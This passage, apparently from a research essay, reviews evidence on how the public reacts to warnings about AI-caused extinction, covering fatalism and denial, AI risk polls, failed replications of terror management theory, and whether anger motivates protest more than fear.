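Dire warnings may lead some people to deny a danger, but the best-known experiments on this were small. Whether such warnings make people give up is even less certain, because researchers have assumed fatalism more often than they have measured it.

Critics of doom-laden messages often run together four reactions:

- Fatalism: the danger is real and nothing can stop it.
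- Avoidance: I don't want to think about it.
- Denial: it can't be true, because that would be unbearable.
- Reasoned disagreement: the evidence doesn't convince me.

If readers reject a dire warning because they weighed its evidence and disagreed, that doesn't show that frightening people backfires, since a calm warning with the same evidence would have failed too. In the extended parallel process model (EPPM), avoidance and denial are forms of fear control. A reader who believes in the threat but not in any remedy is already close to fatalism.

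A researcher could tell the four responses apart by asking people how likely a catastrophe is, before and after they read a warning, and how likely it would be if governments tried hard to prevent it. The researcher could also offer them more articles and see what they choose. The table gives invented answers from four readers of the bare warning.

| Reader | Likelihood before | Likelihood after | Likelihood after, if governments try to prevent it | Further reading |
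|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalist | 20% | 40% | 40% | Perhaps |
| Avoider | 20% | 20% | 10% | None |
| Denier | 20% | 5% | 3% | Only criticism of the warning |
| Reader who disagrees | 2% | 2% | 1% | Perhaps |

Fatalism is easy to identify here because the fatalist's estimate is the same whether or not governments act. Denial looks much like disagreement after the warning, since both readers give low estimates and can defend them. The only sign of denial is the fall from 20% to 5%, which a survey that questions people only once would miss. Even that fall doesn't prove denial, because a reader may reasonably trust a lurid article less. A better test would present the same evidence in a mild and a dire version, and check whether belief in the risk falls mainly among people with a particular reason to find the dire version upsetting.

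### Dire messages and a just world

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer came close to this test with two experiments on global warming, reported in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They reasoned that many people need to see the world as just, orderly and stable. A catastrophe that would hurt people who did nothing to cause it contradicts that belief, and people can protect the belief by deciding that the catastrophe isn't coming. In Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* (2010), Willer says that people may respond "by discounting evidence for global warming."

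Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire* describes the first experiment. Students answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. They then read a news article on global warming. Half read a version that ended with dire warnings, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, the dire ending increased scepticism and the hopeful one reduced it. The endings did not have this effect on students with a weak belief in a just world.

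A general loss of trust in lurid articles can't easily explain that pattern, because it should have affected both kinds of student. But people who believe in a just world may differ from others in many ways, so Feinberg and Willer tried to change the belief. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, they asked 45 people online to unscramble sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest got ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Dire messages again produced more scepticism in the first group.

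The logic is good, but the sample is very small. With 45 people split into two groups, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.85 or larger, roughly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. When small experiments do find an effect, their estimates of its size tend to be too high.

In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles, Feinberg and colleagues called Feinberg and Willer's original studies underpowered and noted that public opinion on climate change had shifted. They proposed several replications with 6,860 people in total, some repeating the original methods and others testing the same idea in new ways. The 2011 result is therefore best treated as a plausible hypothesis about some readers, although people often cite it as a general law.

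The climate megastudy described earlier is much larger, and its gloomy message did not reliably change average belief in climate change. That makes widespread denial unlikely, but it doesn't rule out denial among people who believe in a just world. Their belief in climate change could have fallen while everyone else's rose, leaving the average about the same.

If the hypothesis is right, the treaty warning should work better than the bare one, because the treaty serves the same purpose as the hopeful ending. A remedy would also be worth including for readers who will never write a letter, because it may make the danger easier to believe. A warning about extinction might set off other defences too, since it reminds readers of their own death.

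### Believing in extinction without worrying about it

Polls on AI show a gap between perceived risk and daily worry that looks like avoidance. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 Americans and estimated that 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought so for the next ten years. Yet 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

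Wilson finds this gap striking and argues that if 22% think extinction is moderately likely, at least 22% should worry a lot. Wilson thinks the gap exists because people don't understand the risk, and suggests that explaining it would close the gap. In Wilson's pilot study, 79% of readers said they had become more concerned. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just read a warning may say out of politeness that it worked. Still, the result would be odd if people usually responded to such warnings with denial.

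But people can believe in a danger and stay calm for ordinary reasons. Fifty years is a long time, and most people have more immediate concerns, such as paying rent. In the same survey, 42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction and only 4% picked AI, and presumably most of that 42% don't spend much time worrying about nuclear war either. Rethink Priorities didn't ask how much people worried about other issues, so we can't tell whether the 72% figure reflects unusual calm.

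The survey also found that people who thought extinction more likely tended to worry more. If the people who took the danger most seriously often avoided thinking about it, that link should have been weak or reversed. Worry was linked even more strongly to expecting AI to do more harm than good. Rethink Priorities suggests that people can picture losing a job more easily than human extinction, and may dwell on it because they feel they could do something to adapt.

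Some people might also have hidden their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, both higher than the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have understated their own belief, or they may just have misjudged other people's.

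These figures are now out of date. In Rethink Priorities' survey of about 5,600 Americans in early 2025, the share worrying little or not at all had fallen from 72% to 56%. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, though nearly all of that rise had happened by summer 2023. In August, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, including 48% of those who use it every day, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

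Worry has grown over the years when warnings about AI became common. The warnings didn't necessarily cause the increase, because AI has also changed enormously and these questions cover every kind of harm. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings have mostly discouraged people from thinking about the subject.

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction still don't rank it among their top issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI.

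About 2% of voters (27% minus 25%) expect AI to wipe out humanity and also put it in their top two issues. So around 7% of voters who expect extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of other voters (4 of the remaining 73 points). Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

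It would be harsh to conclude from this that people don't care. A voter has only two choices, and someone struggling with prices may use both on the economy. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Many of the 27% may also have given an answer they had never considered before and will never act on. Rethink Priorities raised the same worry about its 2023 poll and called such answers "pseudo-opinions". None of these explanations requires people to be avoiding a frightening thought. To show avoidance, a researcher would have to observe it directly, for example by counting how many people skip an article on extinction but read an equally interesting one about AI in farming.

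### Why people rejected the extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' first survey on the statement, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. The organisation then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorises the reasons given by the 31% of this sample who disagreed. Each person could give more than one reason.

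| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Someone can think that and still want strict rules for AI, so the most common reason for disagreeing with the statement isn't denial. Others put climate change first, and younger respondents were more likely than older ones to give priority to other problems (43% versus 28%).

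The people who said AI wasn't a threat yet often gave evidence. One couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably, and another had written a research paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, which still hadn't happened. Rethink Priorities was surprised by how many people thought a danger that hadn't arrived needed no attention now. That argument is weak, but people can make it without being terrified, as they do about pensions.

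Confidence that people can control AI looks more like wishful thinking, but unfamiliarity with the subject explains it at least as well as defensiveness does. Some respondents said that AI does only what people program it to do, and one asked why nobody could just shut off the computer. Some experts agree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 41% of AI experts who were less familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check) agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI," compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Unfamiliarity may not account for the whole gap, because people who already take the danger seriously are also more likely to have learned the vocabulary.

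Researchers can also worry about AI without putting extinction first. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. More mentioned the control of future systems, and many more mentioned how people use AI once it leaves the laboratory. These answers are not a good reason to conclude that most researchers are in denial.

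The bare assertion that AI won't cause extinction is the hardest response to interpret because it gives no reason. Some of the 23.4% who gave it may have been defending themselves against a horrible thought. A few comments elsewhere sound like reactions to the mood of the statement ("I don't like the fearful/pessimistic approach"), but most read like ordinary doubt.

Changes in people's views over time can help show whether their doubt reflects denial. People who doubted the danger in 2023 because chatbots were clumsy should doubt it less now that AI systems are much more capable. If they are just as doubtful for a new reason, denial becomes a more likely explanation. Rethink Priorities would need to survey the same people again, since a new sample can't show who changed their mind.

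Rethink Priorities' coding provides no evidence about fatalism because it covered only people who disagreed that preventing extinction should be a global priority. A fatalist could easily agree that it should be a priority and still expect the effort to fail.

### Despair among people who are already convinced

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe, and that people should aim to die with more dignity by improving the odds, however poor. Because he posted it on April Fools' Day, it was unclear how literally to take the announcement.

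Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, improving the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 adds as much dignity as improving them from 1:10 to 2:10. The strategy therefore isn't fatalism in the sense used here, which is the belief that effort makes no difference. Yudkowsky thought effort made a small difference that was still worth devoting a career to.

But readers could easily take the title as permission to stop trying. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game, and a good player plans as though it will turn up. Yudkowsky had warned against a similar approach, because people who allow themselves one lucky assumption tend to add others. A plan that relies on three assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, applies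 to fewer than 1% of possible futures.

Yudkowsky and Ladish both wanted people to keep working, but disagreed partly about which words would encourage them to do so. An experiment could test this. Their posts can't show how common despair is among people who work on AI safety, or whether the most pessimistic of them do less work.

Clinical evidence doesn't settle the question either. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, lists fear of a catastrophic future as one of five kinds of anxiety about AI, along with fears about jobs, skills, surveillance and what makes humans special. It notes that warnings from prominent experts may strengthen such fears. But AI anxiety isn't a recognised diagnosis, and there is little evidence that it causes mental illness. The review cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which stress about AI technology accounted for about 12%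 of the variation in anxiety, but the stress measure covered the strain of living with technology, not fear of extinction.

Jo advises clinicians to check whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the real threat and whether the patient avoids information about AI. It is hard to judge whether fear of an AI catastrophe is proportionate, because experts disagree widely about the size of the threat.

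Higher figures for AI anxiety are suspect. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia through social media and reported that 96% feared death in the context of AI. The questionnaire took general statements, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", and put a phrase about recent AI development in front of each one. Almost half of the participants said they were unaware of recent AI such as ChatGPT, and most were probably reporting anxiety about death in general rather than about AI.

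In a conference poster, *Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era*, Zhou (2026) hypothesises that people with more existential anxiety about AI rely more on repression and denial. The abstract gives no results.

It is unclear whether anxious people act more, even on climate change, which researchers have studied for longer than AI risk. *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* cites an American Psychological Association survey in which people with eco-anxiety were twice as likely to say they felt motivated to change their behaviour, and a study by Clayton and Karazsia that found no correlation between climate anxiety and behaviour. Both findings could hold if anxious people want to act more but don't. The Canadian letter-writing experiment described earlier suggests that the effect of anxiety also depends on the person,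 since worry was associated with sending the letter only among the most radical supporters.

### How often has anyone measured fatalism?

To measure fatalism, researchers have to ask about it separately from belief in the danger. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* did this with people aged 50 and over in England, grouping them by their answers. It classed 11.1% as aware of the risk but fatalistic, and 5.8% as dismissive of it. Fatalists outnumbered deniers by about two to one, so a campaign aimed only at deniers could miss the larger problem. But a survey of this kind can't show whether warnings made anyone fatalistic.

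The results of a 2026 study led by Matthew Billet don't fit the idea that expecting doom makes people passive. Nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans surveyed said the world would end in their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. The researchers asked how soon people expected the end, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much personal influence they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global risks, while those who thought a divine power controlled it were less likely to support prevention.

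Earlier research had suggested that people who expect the world to end soon care less about the future, but Billet says in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now* that this expectation "actually predicted greater support for extreme action". This is encouraging for people who warn about AI catastrophe, since humans would be the cause of it. A warning that presents AI as unstoppable may lose this advantage by making the danger sound fated. These findings are correlations, though, and they concern support for action, not whether people act.

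Elsewhere, researchers have mostly inferred fatalism from other findings. Billet also says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation, but the survey results above don't show this. Some of the megastudy's researchers wrote on Resilience that people who think we are all doomed might skip a vaccination or lie on the couch on election day, and that this was "pretty much what we found". They had found that people planted fewer trees after a gloomy message, but none of the study's four main outcomes was a belief that it was too late to act.

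*Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels* classified 29% of the Spanish-language posts it examined about climate change as "catastrophic thinking or fatalism". Young activists wrote many of these posts, so the category would group people who expect disaster and organise marches with people who have given up.

In *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), a frequently cited paper on climate imagery, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found that frightening pictures caught people's attention and made climate change seem important, but could also leave people feeling unable to do anything about it. This loss of self-efficacy might lead to fatalism, but someone can feel powerless personally and still think governments could solve the problem.

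*Climate Catastrophe*, a study from Wellington, New Zealand, varied how frightening a climate message was and whether it explained what people could do. The more frightening version made no overall difference to people's intentions to act, alone or with others. If frightening messages regularly made people give up, it should have reduced those intentions. Explaining what people could do made them more willing to join collective action, such as protests and petitions.

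The two surveys that measured fatalism separately didn't test a warning, and the experiments on warnings mostly measured belief, intentions or behaviour instead. Rethink Priorities' polls on AI recorded how likely people thought extinction was and how much they worried, but not whether they thought anyone could still prevent it, so the polls can't be used to estimate how many people are fatalistic about AI.

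## Do extinction warnings trigger defences against thoughts of death?

A warning about human extinction reminds readers of their own deaths, and some psychologists think such reminders make people defensive. AI warnings could have this effect, but the evidence is weak. The theory behind the idea has done badly in large replications, and nobody seems to have tested it on a warning about AI.

### Terror management theory

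Terror management theory is an attempt to explain how people live with the knowledge that they will die. According to the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory*, the social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in 1986. They proposed that people control their terror of death by holding a cultural worldview, such as a religion or a belief in their nation, and by feeling that they live up to its values. A worldview can offer literal immortality, through a soul that survives death, and symbolic immortality, through fame, works of art or a contribution to one's community.

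The theory describes two kinds of defence. People who are consciously thinking about death try to get rid of the thought, for instance by telling themselves that they are healthy and have decades left. Once they are no longer conscious of the thought, they hold more firmly to their worldview and try to boost their self-esteem.

Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) describe the standard experiment in *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects*. Some participants write about their own death, and the rest write about something neutral, such as watching television. Everyone then does an unrelated task, to give them time to stop thinking about death. Finally, they read an essay that either praises or criticises their country, and rate the essay and its writer.

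Suppose people who wrote about television rate the patriotic writer 6 out of 9 and the critic 5, while people who wrote about death rate them 7 and 4. The second group prefers the patriotic writer by 3 points instead of 1. Researchers call the extra 2 points worldview defence.

### The argument about AI

The Seismic Foundation's *From Catastrophic to Concrete* applied the theory to AI. It argued that people who are reminded of death defend their self-esteem and worldview, and so play down, avoid or reject the message that reminded them. On this view, a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" (the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares) catches people's attention, but most then dismiss it. The report suggested that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" existential risk.

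Even a solid result from the standard experiment would not show that people reject a warning because it reminds them of death, since participants judge someone who criticises their country, not the instructions that made them think about death. Seismic also cites more relevant research on people's reluctance to talk about death, even with loved ones during cancer care. But people may avoid a painful conversation and still believe what a doctor tells them.

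Two of Seismic's own examples of successful communication are about death. One is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which Seismic says influenced public opinion and policy. The other is the August 2025 news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. Online searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing that month.

Seismic attributes the film's success to audiences having seen pictures of Hiroshima, and to many people remembering the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, people can cope with death in a message as long as they can picture the danger. The problem with warnings about extinction by AI would then be that the danger is unfamiliar, which Seismic offers as a separate explanation. The suicide stories are weaker evidence against the theory, because a reader can grieve for someone else's child without thinking about their own death.

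### Has the basic effect replicated?

Most large attempts to replicate worldview defence have failed. In the best-known one, *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) recruited 21 American laboratories to repeat a 1994 experiment by Greenberg's team on more than 2,200 people. To test whether expert advice would strengthen the effect, they had about half the labs design their own version from the published article and the rest follow a procedure that several of the original researchers had helped to develop. Neither group found an effect. The final estimate was 0.07 on a scale nearly identical to d (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

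Supporters of the theory objected. At least one of the original researchers disliked the timing. The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, which might have changed how students reacted to essays for and against America.

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski argued in 2020 that Klein's team had departed from its own published plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people per condition in each lab. When they applied that rule, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues describe the dispute in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* and show how much data the reanalysis excluded. Chatard's main analyses kept only seven labs, all of which had followed the expert procedure. The strictest analysis also kept only white, American-born participants who identified strongly with American culture, because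 the original researchers thought the effect might be limited to them. That left 225 people, too few to settle whether the effect exists.

Hoogeveen and colleagues then analysed the data in 45 different ways, varying which labs and participants they included. Of these analyses, 43 favoured no effect and two slightly favoured an effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7. When they used as much of the data as possible (2,211 people), the results were about ten times more probable if death reminders had no effect than if they had the same positive effect in every lab.

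Other teams have also struggled to replicate the effect. *Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience* reports three studies, the largest with 1,356 people, and a combined effect of 0.09 that was not quite significant. The researchers designed the studies to fix what they saw as flaws in earlier replications. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports further failed replications with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

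Hundreds of studies have reported results supporting the theory. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) examined between 643 and 825 of them using several statistical tools that correct for journals' preference for positive results, though the tools often disagreed. They concluded that some of the studies probably reflect a real effect, but that most were too small and many of the results may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18 (a d of about 0.37) and to follow expert guidance strictly. A harsher commentary, Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), suggests that their review may be the "nail in the coffin" for the theory.

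Thinking about death probably makes some people slightly more defensive in some circumstances. That is a much weaker basis for Seismic's case than the "well-established principles of human psychology" it cites.

### Do people push thoughts of death away?

According to *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, the idea that people first suppress thoughts of death is a post hoc assumption, which researchers adopted to explain why they often found effects after a delay but not immediately.

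Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Registered Replication Report*, with 22 labs in 11 countries and about 3,400 students. Participants wrote about their own death or about dental pain. Some then took a word test immediately, while others first read a news article about a renovated hotel. In the more common version of the test, people filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could be completed as words related to death. COFF_ _ could become "coffee" or "coffin", and SK_ _L could become "skill" or "skull".

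People who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average, or about one extra word for every six people. Those who took the test without a delay produced 0.20 more than those who had read about the hotel. If people suppressed thoughts of death and the thoughts later returned, the delay should have increased the number of death-related words rather than reduced it.

So a reminder of death does seem to make people think about death slightly more, though the effect appears to fade. But the labs collected the data during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when students in both groups may already have been thinking about death. The test also can't detect every defence, since someone could think about death and still dismiss a warning as nonsense.

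### Do messages that mention death work less well?

Fear appeals provide a more direct test than essays about America, because researchers measure whether people accept the frightening message itself. In 89 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the message used the word "death". They tested three predictions from terror management theory:

- Mentioning death should help when the advice gives people a way to feel good about themselves, as dieting may.
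- It should hurt when the advice is to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning.
- It should work better after a delay, when people have stopped trying to refute the message.

| Type of fear appeal | Effect with the word "death" | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that boosts self-esteem | 0.39 (15 samples) | 0.22 (23 samples) |
| Advice to give up a source of self-esteem | −0.11 (18 samples) | 0.48 (6 samples) |
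| Any advice, measured the same day | 0.16 (70 samples) | 0.34 (124 samples) |
| Any advice, measured 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (5 samples) | 0.02 (18 samples) |
| Any advice, measured more than 14 days later | 0.35 (14 samples) | 0.46 (13 samples) |

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the data supported none of the predictions. The closest result was an effect of −0.11 for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up a source of self-esteem. Its confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.18, so it isn't clear evidence that such messages backfire. Several of the samples behind it were also very small. Two of the most negative results, −1.07 and −1.17, came from samples of 45 and 25 people who were strongly committed to drunk driving.

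The theory may have come closer to success than this verdict suggests. Tannenbaum and colleagues used a strict test, counting two averages as different only if their confidence intervals did not overlap. The intervals for −0.11 and 0.48 overlap only between 0.00 and 0.18. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. For the same-day gap between 0.16 and 0.34, the figure is about 2%.

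These calculations are weak evidence for the theory. Enough comparisons will produce a few gaps like these by chance, and Tannenbaum and colleagues report that a regression analysis led them to the same conclusions as the intervals did. The messages also differed in many ways besides the word "death", including their topic. Even the same-day messages that mentioned death had an effect clearly above zero, so people did not generally reject them.

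The coding also counted a message about AIDS or smoking as mentioning death only if it contained the word "death". By that rule, neither "everyone dies" nor the bare warning's "it could kill everyone" would count. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether deadly subjects put people off, and better evidence about whether the word "death" does.

### Is extinction the same as one's own death?

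A warning of human extinction differs from an ordinary reminder of death in ways that could make people less defensive or more so. Everyone is certain to die, but an AI catastrophe may never happen, and the treaty warning explains how governments could prevent one. But extinction would also destroy what makes an ordinary death easier to accept, because nobody would be left to read a dead author's books or remember a dead parent.

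The closest experiments are the five studies in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016), which examined how people reacted to an article predicting the end of humanity. People who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who did not. Lifshin's explanation is that believers expect to live on even if humanity doesn't.

Levesque (2016) reports in PsyPost that in one of the studies, with 81 people, believers and non-believers were about equally willing to accept an unrelated scientific article, so the believers weren't just more trusting of science. But many religions already teach that the world will end, which could explain the result without any fear of death.

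The later studies are harder to explain that way, because they changed what believers were thinking about. Believers who answered questions about symbolic immortality before reading the article agreed with it less. In a study of 144 people, Lifshin's team compared these questions with reminders of participants' own death and of severe dental pain. Believers who answered the questions agreed with the article less than those in either of the other groups.

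If this is right, thoughts of losing one's legacy make people resist news of extinction more than thoughts of dying do. In the last study, the article put the end of humanity 50 to 200 years away, so that participants wouldn't expect it to kill anyone they knew. The questions about symbolic immortality still had an effect.

These findings need replication before anyone relies on them. The four studies for which Levesque gives numbers had between 74 and 144 participants, and the main comparisons involved only the believers among them. Many of the results that larger teams have failed to repeat came from small experiments of this kind.

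Evidence on other catastrophes doesn't suggest that people are unable to think about extinction. The climate megastudy gave little sign of widespread denial, and many Americans in Matthew Billet's survey expected the world to end in their lifetime. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, those who felt they had some personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic government measures. That result fits the research on efficacy at least as well as it fits a theory about fear of death.

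No published experiment seems to have measured death-related thoughts after people read a warning about AI. Seismic's message test, which ranked existential risk last, didn't measure them either. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the bare warning or an equally alarming text about AI and jobs, then give both groups the word test. They would have to leave out KI_ _ED, because anyone who has just read "it could kill everyone" is likely to write "killed". If the warning had as large an effect as writing about one's own death, they would need roughly 540 people per group to detect it. They would also need to ask whether readers believed the warning, because Seismic's argument requires that thoughts of death make people reject the warning.

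### People who believe in technological progress

Terror management theory predicts that people's reactions to extinction warnings depend on their worldview. An engineer might find meaning in technological progress, regard AI as humanity's greatest achievement and hope that it will cure ageing. A warning that AI could kill everyone reminds this engineer of death and also threatens the belief that would normally make death bearable. The theory would predict that the engineer reacts strongly, becoming more committed to progress and thinking worse of whoever gave the warning.

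The studies of symbolic immortality support the same conclusion, because an engineer who hopes to be remembered for an invention needs people to survive. Halting AI would also mean giving up work the engineer is proud of, and fear appeals that mentioned death had the worst results when they threatened a source of pride in this way. The theory suggests that such readers would respond better to a warning that presents controllable AI as the next great engineering achievement.

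All of this is inference, and engineers may simply doubt the danger for technical reasons. A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking people who work in technology to write about either their own death or dental pain, and then to rate an essay that criticises AI. Technical doubts should affect both groups equally, so lower ratings from the group that wrote about death would be evidence for the theory.

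## Does anger bring people to act where fear does not?

Anger probably moves people to protest more reliably than fear does. But most of the evidence is about causes other than AI, and it links feelings to intentions more often than to actions. Nobody seems to have tested whether an angry warning about AI catastrophe leads more people to act than a frightening one.

### How anger differs from fear

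Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, argued that anger and fear, which psychologists had mostly studied as two kinds of bad mood, affect judgement in opposite ways because they rest on different beliefs. An angry person feels sure about what happened, holds someone else responsible, and thinks people control the outcome, whereas a frightened person feels unsure what will happen and thinks circumstances control it.

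The bare warning from the first section ("Nobody knows how to control such a system") suits fear. An angry version might go like this:

> The heads of AI companies admit that their product could kill you and your family. They are building it anyway, without asking you, because they want to get rich before their rivals do.

A warning meant to provoke anger can describe the same danger as one meant to provoke fear, but it attributes the danger to particular people who could decide to stop. That also makes it harder to see AI as inevitable.

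Anger can make people take a risk less seriously. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people judged future events pessimistically and angry people judged them optimistically, whether researchers had induced the emotion or people already had it. Angry people's estimates of risk were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, a study of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11, 2001, found that fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered both.

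An angry warning could therefore make readers more willing to confront an AI company but less convinced that a catastrophe is likely. However, Lerner and Keltner studied how emotions spill over into unrelated judgements. Someone who is angry at a company for endangering the world presumably must already believe in the danger.

### What predicts protest

The social identity model of collective action attributes protest to a sense of injustice, a belief that the group can succeed (group efficacy), and identification with the group. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) proposed the model in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* and tested it on 182 samples from earlier research. Collective action correlated about equally with injustice (0.35), efficacy (0.34) and identity (0.38).

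Action correlated more strongly with feelings about injustice, such as anger or resentment (0.49), than with the belief alone that a group was being treated unfairly (0.34).

In the model, identity affects action directly, and also indirectly by strengthening people's sense of injustice and their belief that the group can succeed (efficacy). Van Zomeren and colleagues estimated each link from the 27 samples that measured all four variables. The direct effect of identity on action was 0.21. The indirect effect through injustice adds 0.26 × 0.28, or about 0.07, and the one through efficacy adds 0.19 × 0.28, or about 0.05. The total is about 0.33, with more than a third of it coming through injustice and efficacy.

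Comparing these correlations directly with the average effect of a fear appeal (d = 0.29) would overstate the advantage of anger, because a correlation of 0.49 describes people who are already angry, and a campaigner has to make them angry first. Suppose the correlation between reading an angry message and feeling angry is 0.3. Multiplying that by 0.49, as Boster and Mongeau did with the equivalent correlations for fear, gives about 0.15, which corresponds to a d of about 0.3. An angry message would then do no better than an ordinary fear appeal.

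The correlations were also weaker for actual or self-reported behaviour (0.21 to 0.30) than for intentions (0.36 to 0.37). But studies that allowed conclusions about cause, because researchers had manipulated injustice or followed people over time, found about the same correlation for injustice (0.37) as the other studies did (0.36).

This model doesn't include fear, but fear may still motivate collective action. In 2010 van Zomeren, Spears and Colin Leach published two experiments on the climate crisis that separated fear from group efficacy, and reported that each could increase people's willingness to act. So a frightened person who also believes the group can be effective has two reasons to act, much as the EPPM would suggest.

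Anger may have an advantage when one person's contribution is tiny. A reader who works out how much one letter raises the chance of a treaty will find little reason to write it. Brosch, in *From individual to collective climate emotions and actions*, reviews evidence that emotions people feel as members of a group can override calculations of self-interest. *Emotions and distress in response to the climate crisis* found that people who were angrier about climate change also did more for the environment, apparently because they coped by tackling the problem. Both findings concern climate rather than AI, and the second is a correlation.

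### Blame in AI campaigns

AI protest groups have relied on blame from the start. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international pause on the most powerful systems and mostly holds lawful rallies. Stop AI, a California group, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025, Stop AI activist Guido Reichstadter went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind in London.

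These campaigners accuse a few companies of gambling with everyone's lives without anyone's consent, which presents the danger as an injustice. That matters because the model of collective action is about groups that are treated worse than others. Extinction would kill the executives too, but people do not share equally in the decision or in the profits made in the meantime.

The larger campaigns of 2026 combined this accusation with other grievances. Irreplaceable's web page for a protest on 20 October, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, says that "the people" should determine AI's future, "not big tech CEOs". It also quotes someone who puts the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that the protesters also wanted Congress to regulate AI. In London on 5 December, marchers followed giant satirical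 heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

So far the crowds have been small. About two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco in September (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, and the London march drew hundreds (Mills 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Yet 27% of American voters in the poll by The Argument described earlier said AI was likely to cause human extinction.

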